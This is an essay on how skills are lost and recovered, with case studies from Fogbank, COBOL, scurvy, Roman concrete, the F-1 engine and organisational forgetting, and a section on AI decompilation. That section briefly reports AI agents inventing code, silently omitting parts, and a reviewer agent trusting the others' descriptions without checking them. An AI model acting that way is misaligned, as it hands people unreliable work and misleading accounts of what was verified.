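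The agency understood the danger and had a sensible plan. It would open a new plant early enough to allow two years for relearning the process, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute that was easier to make. But the new plant opened about a year late. Work at the pilot plant stopped in 2003, when the agency moved the money elsewhere, and resumed only in part the next year. The agency also dropped the substitute early because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. In its own review of an earlier warhead programme, it had warned that "we did it before so we can do it again" was often a false assumption.

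In March 2007 the agency found problems with the final batches of Fogbank. An emergency effort to fix them failed, and the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late. The overrun came to $69 million:

| What the money paid for | Cost |
|---|---|
| Fixing Fogbank production | $22 million |
| Developing a substitute after all | $23 million |
| Keeping the warhead assembly plant and its technicians ready while they waited | $24 million |

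Los Alamos explained the failure in a 2009 article, *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, which Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* discusses. The original Fogbank had needed an impurity to work properly, and the new plant's cleaner process removed it. Interviewing every retired worker might not have helped, because none of them had known that the impurity mattered. The old process had worked for reasons that nobody understood, like the lasers whose builders happened to keep a wire short.

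In a statement reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency denied that it had ever lost the recipe and said that any new production line for such a complex material would have had difficulties. It admitted that the retirements had made the job harder. The two accounts are compatible, because people can keep a recipe without knowing why it works.

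Critics mostly blamed management. The auditors noted that the new plant opened late by almost exactly as long as the warheads were delayed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation thought the auditors' report suggested poor planning and incompetence. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, which favours disarmament, objected that people had used the lost knowledge to argue for building new warheads, when the agency only needed to give the work some priority. Better management probably would have avoided much of the delay, but the agency would not have needed two years of relearning if it had kept the knowledge.

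The agency did recover production. It said it had been making Fogbank successfully since the spring of 2008 and that the new material was at least as good as the old. *At Oak Ridge* (Jacobson, 2015) reports that the plant was still in use in December 2014, when a chemical spill shut it down. The precedent is encouraging, but the circumstances were favourable. The agency had national laboratories, a surviving pilot plant and plenty of money. The Navy could also keep its old warheads in service for another year, whereas a city whose water supply failed could not wait that long.

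Better records would have helped, but people also have to know that records exist. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made the plutonium cores of most American warheads from 1952 to 1989 and documented its work thoroughly. When the plant closed, the records went into boxes in a vault, where people nearly forgot about them, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

### Old software and retiring operators

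Banks have a similar problem with COBOL, a programming language from 1960. It still handles most cash machine and card transactions, but the engineers who understand it are retiring (Loynds, *This Dying Programming Language Powers Global Infrastructure*, 2026). OpenAI estimates that nearly 40% of the world's banks still rely on COBOL systems (24matins, *OpenAI veut aider les banques à tourner la page du COBOL*, 2026).

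COBOL itself is in no danger of being lost, because any good programmer can learn it from a book. Learning what a particular bank's COBOL programs are for is much harder. Nordqvist (2026), in *COBOL still runs critical business systems*, attributes the survival of such programs to the decades of business rules and data links that have built up around the code. Suppose a program rounds interest down on accounts opened before 1983. The rule might come from a court case or a merger, or it might be a mistake that another program now corrects. The code shows what the program does but not why, and the person who wrote it may be the only one who knows whether the rule is safe to change.

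In the late 1990s, many companies brought COBOL programmers out of retirement to fix software that could not handle dates after 1999. A column from Microsoft (2016) compares this with Fogbank. The programmers were still alive and well enough to work, and companies knew the deadline years in advance, but neither condition will always hold when retired experts are needed.

Operators of electricity grids and nuclear power stations get more formal training than staff in most banks' software departments. They follow written procedures and practise on simulators. But an operator who has spent thirty years at one plant also knows which valve sticks in cold weather and which alarm usually means nothing. If she retires before her replacement arrives, the replacement may have to learn these things during a fault.

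Retirements are at least predictable, so utilities can plan for them. The Tennessee Valley Authority, an American public utility with several nuclear plants, developed a method that others have copied. Managers score each employee from one to five on how soon she is likely to leave, and again on how hard her knowledge would be to replace. They multiply the two scores and start with the employees who have the highest results. They may record what the employee knows, have someone work alongside her, or change the equipment so that nobody needs her knowledge.

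The number of staff close to retirement is a poor measure of the risk of losing knowledge. A utility could lose a third of its operators in five years without much trouble if their successors already worked beside them, while another could lose one person and find that nobody else knew how to restart an old generator.

A utility can also easily mistake a full archive of interviews for a successful programme. To find out whether the interviews worked, it would have to give the successor a difficult fault on a simulator and see what she did. Interviews are likely to miss much of what matters, because an expert can describe only what she knows she knows. Working with the expert for a year gives the successor a chance to notice the rest, though the utility has to pay two people for one job.

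### Whether AI can recover or store lost knowledge

AI has become very good at recovering one kind of lost knowledge, the source code of video games. Source code is the readable version of a program that programmers write. Companies normally release only the finished game, which consists of instructions for a machine, and they sometimes lose the source code they kept. Hobbyists reconstruct it by decompilation, which used to take teams of volunteers years for a single game. By October 2026, AI agents were finishing such projects in months or less.

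TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that decompiling games suits AI because the finished game serves as an answer key. In the strictest form of decompilation, the reconstructed code must produce a program identical to the original, byte for byte. An agent can check this and try again for hours without human help. Volunteers had also already spent five or six years on many of the games, and AI mostly completed the last part.

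Agents did much worse without such a check. *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes a three-month attempt to rebuild a shooting game. After a month, four agents had covered about 80% of it. The game started and loaded its maps, and the code was easy to read, but much of it was wrong. The agents had invented some of the logic and left out parts they judged unnecessary. One agent was supposed to review the others' work, but it relied on their written explanations instead of comparing the code with the original. Heumann concluded that the agents needed an automatic test of whether each piece matched. By October, 83% of the game's functions were identical to the original, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*.

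Even an exact match usually does not recover the programmers' comments or many of the names they chose, because the finished program leaves them out. The AI has to make up new ones. It can work out what the code does, but it may only be able to guess why someone wrote it that way.

Much of the knowledge that societies worry about losing is harder to check than a game:

| Lost knowledge | What survives | How to check a reconstruction | Time for one check |
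|---|---|---|---|
| Source code of a game | The finished game | Compare the two programs | Seconds |
| Business rules in a bank's software | The old program and past transactions | Run both programs on the same transactions | Hours |
| How to make an unusual material | Samples and some records | Make a batch and test it | Weeks or months |
| An operator's judgement in a rare emergency | Logs of past faults | Use a simulator, or wait for the next emergency | Possibly years |

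Bank software is the most promising of the harder cases. *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test* (Smith, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newest models mostly passed the company's tests of converting COBOL programs to newer languages. Smith thinks the real test is preserving the business rules and the exact arithmetic. A bank can check these by comparing the old and new programs' results, but this covers only the cases the bank thinks to run, and matching the old results also preserves old mistakes. 24matins reports that experts still need to supervise the work. AI may therefore do more to relieve the shortage of people who can read COBOL than the shortage of people who know why a bank has a particular rule.

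AI could have searched the surviving Fogbank records and suggested what to test. But it would have found no record of the impurity unless someone had measured it and noted that it mattered. Engineers would still have needed a plant where they could make one batch after another.

AI can also store some knowledge that nobody has written down, as the customer-support software seems to have done with the best agents' habits. A utility might similarly preserve a lot of useful know-how, especially about common faults, by training an AI on its operators' decisions before they retire. But rare faults would appear in the records only a few times, if at all. And if the operators' successors always let the AI decide, the staff would still lose that know-how.

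The decompilation hobby shows how AI can recover technical knowledge while making it less attractive to learn. On 15 October 2026, decomp.dev, a website that tracked volunteers' progress on hundreds of games, announced that it was closing. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, quotes its administrator as saying that AI had broken "the community aspect of decompilation". People were copying unfinished projects and having AI complete them, without contributing anything useful to the originals. The site's progress bars, which had motivated volunteers when each fraction of a percent took real effort, now encouraged people to run up the numbers with AI.

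The game decompilation site decomp.dev closed only partially, removing its public index and refusing new projects but keeping the pages and data for existing ones, according to Kicevski (2026), in *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community*. Its administrator, Luke Street, does not oppose AI and thinks it speeds up the work considerably when people guide it and review the code. He objects more to the loss of the hobby's purpose. VGC reports in *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) that the volunteers wanted to understand how the games worked, whereas many people now release AI-made versions without understanding the code at all.

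Street describes one hobby, and nobody has measured whether fewer people are learning these skills. More games now have readable source code than ever, so a curious beginner has more to study. But she has less reason to do the slow work that taught earlier volunteers, and AI still benefits from what they learned. TechSpot credits part of AI's success to tools people had built over the years, including a program for comparing code that Street published.

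## How societies have lost techniques, and how many practitioners a skill needs

A skill that passes from person to person usually loses something at each step, because most learners never become as good as the best person they learn from. A large group can make up for this because a few of its learners will probably do better than their teacher, but a small group may have nobody who does. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich built a mathematical model of this to explain why the Aboriginal people of Tasmania had simpler tools than their ancestors. Archaeologists still argue about whether the model fits Tasmania, and societies have also lost techniques for reasons that have little to do with population size.

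### Henrich's model

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) models a population in which each person has a score for one skill, such as making fishing nets. In every generation, all N learners copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. The most common result falls below that person's score by an amount α, and β measures how widely the results vary. Occasionally, a lucky mistake or a successful experiment makes a learner better than the person copied. This happens to about one learner in 1,100 if α is seven times β, and about one in 8,100 if α is nine times β.

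The scores follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, whose average lies 0.577β above its peak. The change in average skill from one generation to the next then takes three steps to work out:

1. The best of N people will typically score β × ln N above the group's average, where ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling the group raises the best score by about 0.69β.
2. The learners who copy that person end up, on average, α − 0.577β below the best score.
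3. Subtracting the loss in step 2 from the lead in step 1 gives the change in average skill, −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

Average skill stays level when this change is zero, which happens when the number of learners is N* = exp(α/β − 0.577). Average skill rises if the group is larger than this threshold and gradually falls if it is smaller. The threshold is about 616 learners when α is seven times β, and about 4,550 when it is nine times β. Mesoudi's *Model 9*, a tutorial on the model, gives a small example in which α is only twice β, so five learners are enough. The table shows the change per generation, in units of β, for the two harder skills.

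| Learners | Easier skill (α/β = 7) | Harder skill (α/β = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | +0.26 | −1.74 |
| 1,000 | +0.48 | −1.52 |
| 4,000 | +1.87 | −0.13 |
| 5,000 | +2.09 | +0.09 |

With 1,000 learners, a society would keep getting better at the easier skill while losing the harder one. (Henrich describes 4,000 learners as enough for slow improvement in the harder skill, but his equation gives a slight decline.) The harder skill is lost even though everyone in the model finds the best teacher and nobody is lazy or forgetful. Someone may rediscover a lost improvement, but it will tend to disappear again because too few people are learning from her.

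In the model as written, skill can rise or fall indefinitely. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (Mesoudi, 2011) adds the more realistic assumption that knowledge becomes harder to learn as it becomes more complex, which limits how much a society can accumulate.

### The dispute over Tasmania

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between about 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians used only about 24 kinds of tool, whereas people on the mainland across the strait had hundreds more, including nets, spear-throwers and boomerangs. At one Tasmanian site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, and one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Later layers contained no bone tools. Henrich thinks the Tasmanians also lost the techniques for fishing and making warm clothing.

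Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at the time of European contact. He leaves out children, older people unlikely to take up new skills, and whichever sex did not do the work, which gives about 800 learners. Tasmanian stone tools, which were presumably easier to make, improved slightly during the same period, as the model predicts. Henrich also argues that the climate cannot explain the losses, because people in colder Tierra del Fuego had fishing nets, bows, bone tools and sewn clothes. Tierra del Fuego had about twice Tasmania's population, and its people stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

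Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, object that bone points are the only tools the Tasmanians are known to have given up. People could make them easily by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians kept making baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which were harder. If their small population had caused the loss, they should have lost these harder skills first.

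The anthropologist Dwight Read and Claes Andersson offer a different explanation in *The Evolution of Cultural Complexity* (2016). They point out that people had used bone points mainly in very cold periods, probably for making clothes, and needed them less as the climate warmed. Fish may not have been worth catching either, because the Tasmanian diet already had plenty of protein but lacked fat and carbohydrate. Henrich's comparison with Tierra del Fuego weakens the argument from climate, but it doesn't show that bone points were hard to make. The case for Tasmania as an example of the model is therefore weak.

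The model itself has held up better. Vaesen and colleagues doubt that people in small societies usually copy the best practitioner, since many studies suggest that children learn mostly from their parents. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that the original model already allowed for this. If people copy the best practitioner only a tenth of the time and their parents otherwise, skill changes a tenth as fast but the threshold stays the same. The effect vanishes only if nobody learns from an especially skilled person. Vaesen himself had tested the model under other assumptions in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012) and found that it "largely withstands" them.

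Read is more concerned about how researchers apply the model. *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model* accepts the mathematics but says that one assumption behind applying it to hunter-gatherers is false. Read and Andersson (2020), in *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution*, add that the model needs implausibly high levels of skill to work as claimed. Andersson and Read also note that a skill may become simpler as people get worse at it. A plainer fishing net is easier to copy, so α falls and the craft may survive in a simpler form.

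Their best counterexample is a group of about 400 Inuit in eastern Greenland who made a harpoon with 36 parts. By Henrich's method of counting, the group would have had only about 80 learners for a craft practised by one sex. According to Andersson and Read, Henrich now agrees that the complexity of Inuit tools reflects the demands of the environment.

Comparisons between societies give mixed results on whether larger populations have more complex tools. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside another possible cause, and only two of them linked larger populations to more complex tools. One of those two covered ten groups in Oceania, and its result depends heavily on Hawaii. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found more varied and complex tools in larger populations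 among 40 farming and herding groups. Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food predicts complex tools better than population does, according to *Expanding the causal menu*. Henrich and colleagues answer that these studies mostly counted the people in each group, whereas the population in the model includes everyone who shares knowledge, including neighbours. The objection is fair, but it makes the model harder to test, because nobody knows how many people shared knowledge in most past societies.

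### Experiments with groups of different sizes

Laboratory experiments avoid that problem because researchers can decide who learns from whom. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* (2013) describes an experiment in which Maxime Derex and colleagues recruited 366 male students to play a computer game. Groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 players drew arrowheads, which were easy and earned a modest score, or fishing nets, which were harder but could earn more. Players could look at earlier drawings before making their own. Over 15 rounds, the larger groups were more likely to keep both techniques.

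Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the larger groups performed worse. They also argued that a group of 16 would be more likely than a pair to retain a technique by chance, even if nobody learned from anyone else. Derex, Beugin and colleagues replied that they expect group size to matter mainly through this kind of sampling. Both points can be true, since a large group may keep more techniques without its average member being any better at them.

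In 2014, Muthukrishna and colleagues tested image editing and knot tying over several generations of participants. Those who could learn from five people in the previous generation did better than those who could learn from only one. In *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, Kempe and Mesoudi found a similar advantage for groups of three in solving jigsaw puzzles.

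Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, found the reverse when 543 students made paper planes. Some students worked alone and made eight planes each. The others made one plane each, after studying the planes made by the one, two or four people before them. The table shows how much farther the planes flew in the eighth round than in the first.

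| Whom the students could learn from | Change in average distance |
|---|---|
| Nobody, but they made eight planes each | +1.38 m |
| One person | +1.21 m |
| Two people | +0.22 m |
| Four people | −0.23 m |

The larger groups started with better planes to copy but failed to build on them. Fay and colleagues suspect that students who had to study several planes could not remember any of them well. In Muthukrishna's experiments, participants could pick the most successful person and ignore the rest. In *Reply to Martens*, Fay and colleagues agree it is plausible that a cue showing who was respected would have helped their larger groups. In *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024) had people combine virtual tools to build totem poles. Everyone could look up the others' discoveries at any time, and groups of four scored higher than pairs.

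Larger groups seem to help when learners can easily identify and study the best example. But the largest group in these experiments had 16 members, and the sessions were short, so the experiments can't confirm a threshold of several hundred people or show what happens over generations.

### Applying the model to a shrinking profession

Nobody has measured α or β for a modern profession, so planners can't use 616 or 4,550 as a minimum number of surgeons or grid engineers. Even a small error in the ratio would change the threshold considerably, since each increase of one in α/β multiplies it by 2.7. The model also leaves out some ways of coping. Vaesen and colleagues point out that people can practise more, and that a few full-time specialists may be better than many people who do the work occasionally.

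A skill's survival depends on how many people can learn from the best practitioner. A country with 50 specialists may be in no danger of losing the skill if they train abroad and watch one another work, while 5,000 specialists split among isolated firms that guard their methods may be as vulnerable as small groups.

Books and video make a bigger difference. In Henrich's model, each generation copies its best living practitioner, so losses build up. If every generation can instead copy a recording of the best practitioner ever, their average skill falls below hers once and then stops falling. This works only for what the recording captures. None of the British laboratories that Collins studied had built a working laser from written sources alone.

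*Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* describes an experiment that tested this with knots. Some learners saw only the finished knot, some also saw intermediate steps, and others worked with an experienced partner who could respond to their mistakes. Having a partner helped learners with the most complex knot. A good video can show more than a few intermediate steps, but it can't correct a learner who crosses the wrong strand.

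The danger is therefore greatest for hard skills that people must learn in person. Suppose 10,000 people are learning such a skill, and α is nine times β. Average skill then rises by 0.79β per generation. If AI takes over most of the work and the number of learners drops to 2,500, average skill instead falls by 0.60β per generation. A generation could be thirty years, so managers might not notice the decline for a long time.

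AI could also change how much each beginner learns. If beginners got less from working with experts and α rose from seven to eight times β, the threshold would rise from 616 to about 1,670. That would do as much harm as losing 63% of the learners. An AI tutor that made the skill easier to learn would lower the threshold, so a smaller profession could keep the skill going.

### Scurvy and the wrong lemon

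Britain's Royal Navy lost a working cure for scurvy even though it had plenty of sailors. Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C. It makes the gums bleed and old wounds reopen, and eventually kills. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind divided twelve sailors with scurvy into six pairs and gave each pair a different treatment. The two who received oranges and lemons recovered best, and one was fit for duty within six days.

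Sailors had known that lemons helped against scurvy for well over a century before Lind's experiment. Lind thought scurvy had several causes, including damp air, and recommended preserving the juice by heating it until it thickened, which destroyed much of the vitamin. The popular story that he proved the cure and the Admiralty ignored him for forty years makes his conclusions sound clearer than they were. The navy began issuing lemon juice widely in the 1790s, and scurvy became rare on its ships.

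In the 1860s the British navy switched from Mediterranean lemons to limes from the British West Indies. People often used the words "lemon" and "lime" interchangeably, and doctors generally thought that acid prevented scurvy, so the more acidic lime looked like a good substitute. But lime juice is only about a quarter as protective as lemon juice, and the navy's juice lost most of that protection through storage and contact with air and copper.

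The mistake went unnoticed because steamships had made voyages so short that most crews reached fresh food before they could fall ill. Polar explorers went longer without fresh food, and scurvy crippled a British Arctic expedition in 1875–76 even though the crews had been taking lime juice on board. Some doctors concluded that citrus had never worked against scurvy and blamed bacteria in badly preserved meat. Robert Falcon Scott's first Antarctic expedition, which set out in 1901, followed that theory, and its men developed scurvy too. They recovered when they ate fresh seal meat, which contains some vitamin C.

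Recovery of the lost knowledge began by accident in 1907, when two Norwegian researchers, Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich, were studying another disease and their guinea pigs developed scurvy on a diet of grain. Guinea pigs are among the few animals that can't make their own vitamin C, so scientists could use them to test quickly which foods prevented scurvy. In 1918 researchers in London used them to show that lime juice gave poor protection, and chemists identified the vitamin in the early 1930s.

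The navy never forgot that it should give sailors citrus juice, but like the makers of Fogbank, it didn't know why its recipe worked, so nobody could tell which changes were safe. Training more naval surgeons in the accepted theory would not have helped. The loss lasted about fifty years and ended only when researchers had an easy way to test the theory.

### Roman concrete

Roman builders mixed lime with volcanic ash to make a concrete that set under water. They used it for harbours and for the dome of the Pantheon, which is about 43 metres across and has stood for 1,900 years without steel reinforcement. Western Europeans built little in concrete on that scale for more than a thousand years after the empire fell.

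The recipe for Roman concrete survived, and modern engineers can match the material, despite a popular myth to the contrary. The Roman architect Vitruvius gave a recipe for harbour works of one part lime to two parts ash, and monks copied his book throughout the Middle Ages. Medieval masons went on using lime mortar, and Dutch builders later used volcanic rock from the Rhineland in their waterworks.

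The customers for Roman concrete disappeared, and so did the organisation needed to build with it. Large harbours and public baths required a state that could pay for them, ships to carry ash from the Bay of Naples, and crews who moved between big projects. A medieval town could afford a stone church but had no use for most of this. Masons who never poured large foundations under water had no reason to learn how, so they couldn't teach anyone else.

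Demand eventually brought the technique back. To build his lighthouse on the Eddystone rocks in the 1750s, the English engineer John Smeaton needed a mortar that would harden in the sea. He tested different limes and combined the best with volcanic ash from Italy. Joseph Aspdin patented Portland cement, the ancestor of most modern cement, in 1824.

Ordinary modern concrete can carry considerably heavier loads than Roman concrete. It often decays sooner because the steel bars inside it rust, and the Romans used none. We also judge Roman concrete only by the buildings that survived. Vitruvius describes mixing the lime with water before adding it to the concrete, but he may have left out a useful step. In 2023 a team led by Admir Masic at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found signs that Roman builders had also added quicklime, which is dry and heats up when wet. This leaves lumps of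 lime that can dissolve later and seal small cracks. Engineers had already been able to build good harbours for two centuries without knowing this.

### The F-1 engine

Five F-1 engines powered the first stage of the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. Each produced about 1.5 million pounds of thrust, and they last flew in 1973. NASA, the American space agency, kept the Saturn V's blueprints on microfilm, despite a persistent story that it lost or destroyed them. It also has boxes of other records, and several complete engines survive. Rocketdyne, the company that made the F-1, even collected notes from its staff on how to build it.

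The drawings did not fully describe the engines that flew. Welders and machinists had assembled each F-1 largely by hand, making small adjustments that they often left unrecorded or wrote down only in personal notes. Much of the design also came from trial and error. Early engines were prone to violent pressure waves in the combustion chamber, which nobody could fully explain. Engineers set off small bombs inside running engines and changed the metal plate that injected the fuel until the waves died out quickly.

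In 2012 young NASA engineers in Alabama took apart a stored F-1 engine to learn how it worked. They scanned the parts to make digital models and refurbished the gas generator, a small burner that drives the fuel pumps. They fired the generator in January 2013, almost forty years after the engine's last flight. Companies then proposed an updated engine with far fewer parts, made by modern machines instead of welded by hand, but NASA chose other boosters and nobody built it.

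NASA never seriously tried to build another F-1 engine, so we can't conclude that it couldn't. An exact copy would be slow and expensive to make, since somebody would have to relearn the welding and the factories would need tools that no longer exist. It would also be pointless, because SpaceX's Super Heavy booster, which first flew in 2023, produces about twice the thrust of the Saturn V's first stage with 33 smaller engines. Engineers had kept designing and testing large rocket engines in the meantime, so they could still build powerful rockets after the workshop skills for the F-1 were lost.

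### How often the loss was permanent

People have regained what mattered most in all three cases, and can again prevent scurvy, build in the sea and launch very large rockets. But they haven't revived every exact technique. Nobody has made a new F-1 engine, and historians still don't know the recipe for Greek fire, the incendiary weapon of the Byzantine navy, although modern armies don't need it.

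| Lost technique | Main cause | What helped people recover | Time to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective citrus juice | A wrong theory and a weaker fruit | Guinea pigs that got scurvy | About 50 years |
| Large-scale concrete in the sea | No customers or organised supply | Surviving texts, related mortars and new demand | Over 1,000 years |
| Building the F-1 | The programme ended | Drawings and spare engines | One part fired after 40 years; never rebuilt whole |

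These cases can't give a reliable rate of permanent loss. Famous losses tend to have left written records or impressive ruins, which also make recovery easier. If a small society lost a technique and left no trace of it, nobody would know to count it.

Henrich cites a 1912 account of the Torres Islands, in what is now Vanuatu, whose people had only flimsy bamboo rafts, although their ancestors must have arrived in seaworthy canoes. They had suitable wood and good reason to want better boats. People on the neighbouring Banks Islands had also lost the knowledge of how to make canoes. By the mid-nineteenth century, those on the largest island had partly regained it, but their canoes were cruder than the old ones and could not travel beyond the local islands.

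On this evidence, large, connected societies rarely lose a useful ability permanently. Someone elsewhere usually keeps a related skill, and people will pay to recover the ability once they need it. But recovery can come too late for some of the people who need it. Rediscovering a good treatment for scurvy took fifty years, which is a short time in the history of medicine, but explorers died of the disease in the meantime.

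## Governments and industries that buy what they used to make

Governments and companies often give up a skill on purpose, by paying someone else to do the work. The contractor still has the skill and the buyer can cancel the contract, but to take the work back, the buyer needs people who can do it. Even a buyer who is happy with the contractor needs people who can recognize good work.

### From doing the work to judging it

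A buyer usually loses the ability to provide a service first, then to specify it, and finally to judge it. Suppose a city employs twenty engineers to run its traffic lights and then gives the job to a contractor. It keeps three engineers to manage the contract, and the rest join the contractor or find other work, so within a year or two the city could not run the lights itself. The three can still say exactly what the city needs, because they remember which junctions flood and how long a controller ought to last. But the equipment changes, and after ten years they are asking the contractor what to order. Their successors have never worked on traffic lights, so if the contractor quotes £10 million for a new system, they have no idea whether the price is fair.

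In the 1990s, reformers urged governments to "steer more, row less". This assumes that people can still direct work they have stopped doing. Morris (2023), in *Review*, explains why this may fail when governments buy advice. Advice is hard to evaluate even after receiving it, and a buyer who knows much less than the seller can't make an informed judgement.

### How quickly organisations forget

Economists describe organisational forgetting with a simple equation:

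Eₜ = δEₜ₋₁ + qₜ₋₁

Here Eₜ is a firm's experience at the start of a month, measured in units of output, and qₜ₋₁ is its output the month before. The term δ is the fraction of experience the firm keeps from one month to the next. If δ is 1, the firm loses no experience, and Eₜ equals its total past output.

The best-known estimate of δ comes from Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting*, a study of the 250 TriStar airliners that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. The company learned quickly at first, and the 112th plane took 226,000 hours of labour, about a sixth as many as the first. Airlines then cut their orders, and when Lockheed later sped up production, each plane took more labour than before. An ordinary learning curve, in which experience only accumulates, can't explain this.

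Benkard found that a δ of 0.96 fitted the data well. He thinks much of the loss came from turnover, because a manufacturer that lays people off in a slump often can't rehire them. Union rules also let senior workers move into better jobs that became vacant, so one opening could put as many as ten people into unfamiliar work.

With δ at 0.96, a firm that stopped production would keep 61% of its experience after one year (0.96¹²) and 9% after five (0.96⁶⁰). Benkard also estimated that labour per plane is proportional to experience raised to the power −0.63. A one-year pause would therefore raise the labour needed for the next plane by about 36%, and a five-year pause would multiply it by 4.7, bringing it most of the way back to what the first plane required. The five-year figure is an extrapolation, since Lockheed's output fell as low as four planes a year but never stopped for nearly that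 long.

A factory also loses experience when it slows production. If it makes the same number of planes every month, its experience levels off at 25 months' worth of output, where it loses as much each month as it gains. Halving production would eventually halve that experience and raise the labour needed per plane by about 55%.

Other economists think Benkard's estimate is too high. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes work by Morris Kleiner and two economists who had analysed costs at McDonnell Douglas, Lockheed's rival. They found that parts shortages, strikes and airlines' demands for spare parts explained the rise in costs on one of the company's planes. When they applied the same model to the TriStar, forgetting mattered much less. Benkard had tested for the effect of a strike and found none, so the disagreement is largely about parts shortages. Kleiner and his colleagues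 had no records of Lockheed's shortages, so they used a substitute measure.

Estimates for the Liberty ships, cargo ships that America mass-produced during the Second World War, vary even more. Grubler and Nemet (2012), in *Sources and Consequences of Knowledge Depreciation*, cite one estimate of 26% a month. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used records in the National Archives and concluded that the rate was much lower than earlier researchers had reported and might be zero.

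Slower forgetting also seems common elsewhere. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* reports that 295 suppliers to a car manufacturer lost about 16% of the quality improvements they learned by doing each year. Engineering design firms lose less than 5% a year, according to Grubler and Nemet. These firms lose only 3% of their staff each year and keep their old drawings for reuse.

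| Setting | Estimated loss | Left after a one-year pause | Left after a five-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships, high estimate | 26% a month | 3% | Almost nothing |
| Lockheed TriStar | 4% a month | 61% | 9% |
| Quality gains at car suppliers | 16% a year | 84% | 42% |
| Engineering design firms | Under 5% a year | Over 95% | Over 77% |
| Liberty ships, low estimate | None | 100% | 100% |

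The last two columns assume that firms would go on forgetting at the same rate if they stopped work completely, but few of these researchers could observe a complete stop. The range is also too wide to apply Lockheed's figure to a government department or a power company. *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (Brachet and David, 2011) found that staff turnover at ambulance companies accounted for about twice as much forgetting as the fading of individuals' skills. An organisation can therefore slow the loss considerably by keeping its people, but outsourcing usually means letting them go.

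### Consultants and the state

The British public sector spent about £2.8 billion on management consultants in 2022, according to the University of Bristol's *Improving management consultancy use in the NHS*. Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington argue in *The Big Con* (2023) that such spending weakens governments. Radanović (2024), in *Book review*, describes their central question as what happens to an organisation that stops learning by doing because others do its work. They answer that the consultants learn instead, so the organisation has to hire them again for the next project.

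In Social Europe's *Consultants and the crisis of capitalism*, Mazzucato and Collington add that consultancies take the interesting projects and use them to attract able graduates who might otherwise have joined the civil service. According to Morris's summary of their account, the firms encourage dependence by underpricing their first contracts and cultivating the officials who award the next ones.

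Mazzucato and Collington cite France, where consultancies helped run the Covid-19 vaccination programme. By early January 2021 France had given 5,000 doses, while Germany had given 316,000 and Spain 139,000. This is weak evidence against the consultants, because the French government had also chosen to begin slowly in care homes, with a medical consultation before each injection. Morris, who is sympathetic to their book, calls it deliberately polemical and says they selected evidence to suit their argument.

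English hospitals provide better evidence. The University of Bristol's *Management consultancy and inefficiency in the NHS* summarises a study of 120 hospital trusts between 2009 and 2013. The trusts paid consultants an average of £1.2 million a year each. Those that spent more became slightly less efficient, which cost an average of £10,600 a year on top of the fees, and their patients were no more satisfied. That is less than 1% of the average fees, so the main finding is that hospitals paid a great deal for no overall improvement. However, a third of the heaviest users became moderately more efficient.

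The researchers checked whether struggling hospitals had simply hired more consultants, and concluded that they had not. But they couldn't explain why consultants would make a hospital less efficient. *The management consultancy effect* (2021), a later paper from the same project, suggests that hiring consultants creates demand for more of them. PolicyBristol, the university's policy blog, reports that trusts that had used consultants heavily went on to use them more, despite no gain in efficiency.

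That pattern fits *The Big Con*, but it doesn't show that hospitals had lost any ability. *Beyond hollowing out*, by largely the same team (Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues), looked for signs of such a loss in 125 hospitals over six years and found none. Consultants did not replace managers, and hospitals with more managers hired more consultants. This is good evidence against the claim that hospitals cut their own staff and rely on outsiders instead. However, the study counted managers and did not test what they could do. People can keep their jobs and still lose skills, as the accountants at the Finnish firm did when they forgot how to do part of their work.

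### Rebuilding ability in-house

Britain's Government Digital Service is a partly successful attempt to recover lost ability. In 2011 a parliamentary committee called government computing "a recipe for rip-offs". It blamed departments for relying on a few large suppliers and having too few skilled staff to manage them. The government set up the service that year and hired its own designers and programmers. A small team had already built a prototype of a single government website in twelve weeks for £261,000. The finished site, GOV.UK, replaced the two main government websites in October 2012, and by the end of 2014 more than 300 departments and agencies had moved to it.

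The service also examined other departments' plans for spending on technology and could block bad ones. The government had therefore regained some ability to specify and judge computing work as well as do it. It recovered quickly because private firms had plenty of programmers it could hire.

The service's later record is less impressive. It ran an online identity system, Verify, through outside companies and forecast 25 million users by 2020, but only 3.6 million people had signed up by February 2019. A 2025 government review found that departments still relied heavily on outside suppliers for digital work.

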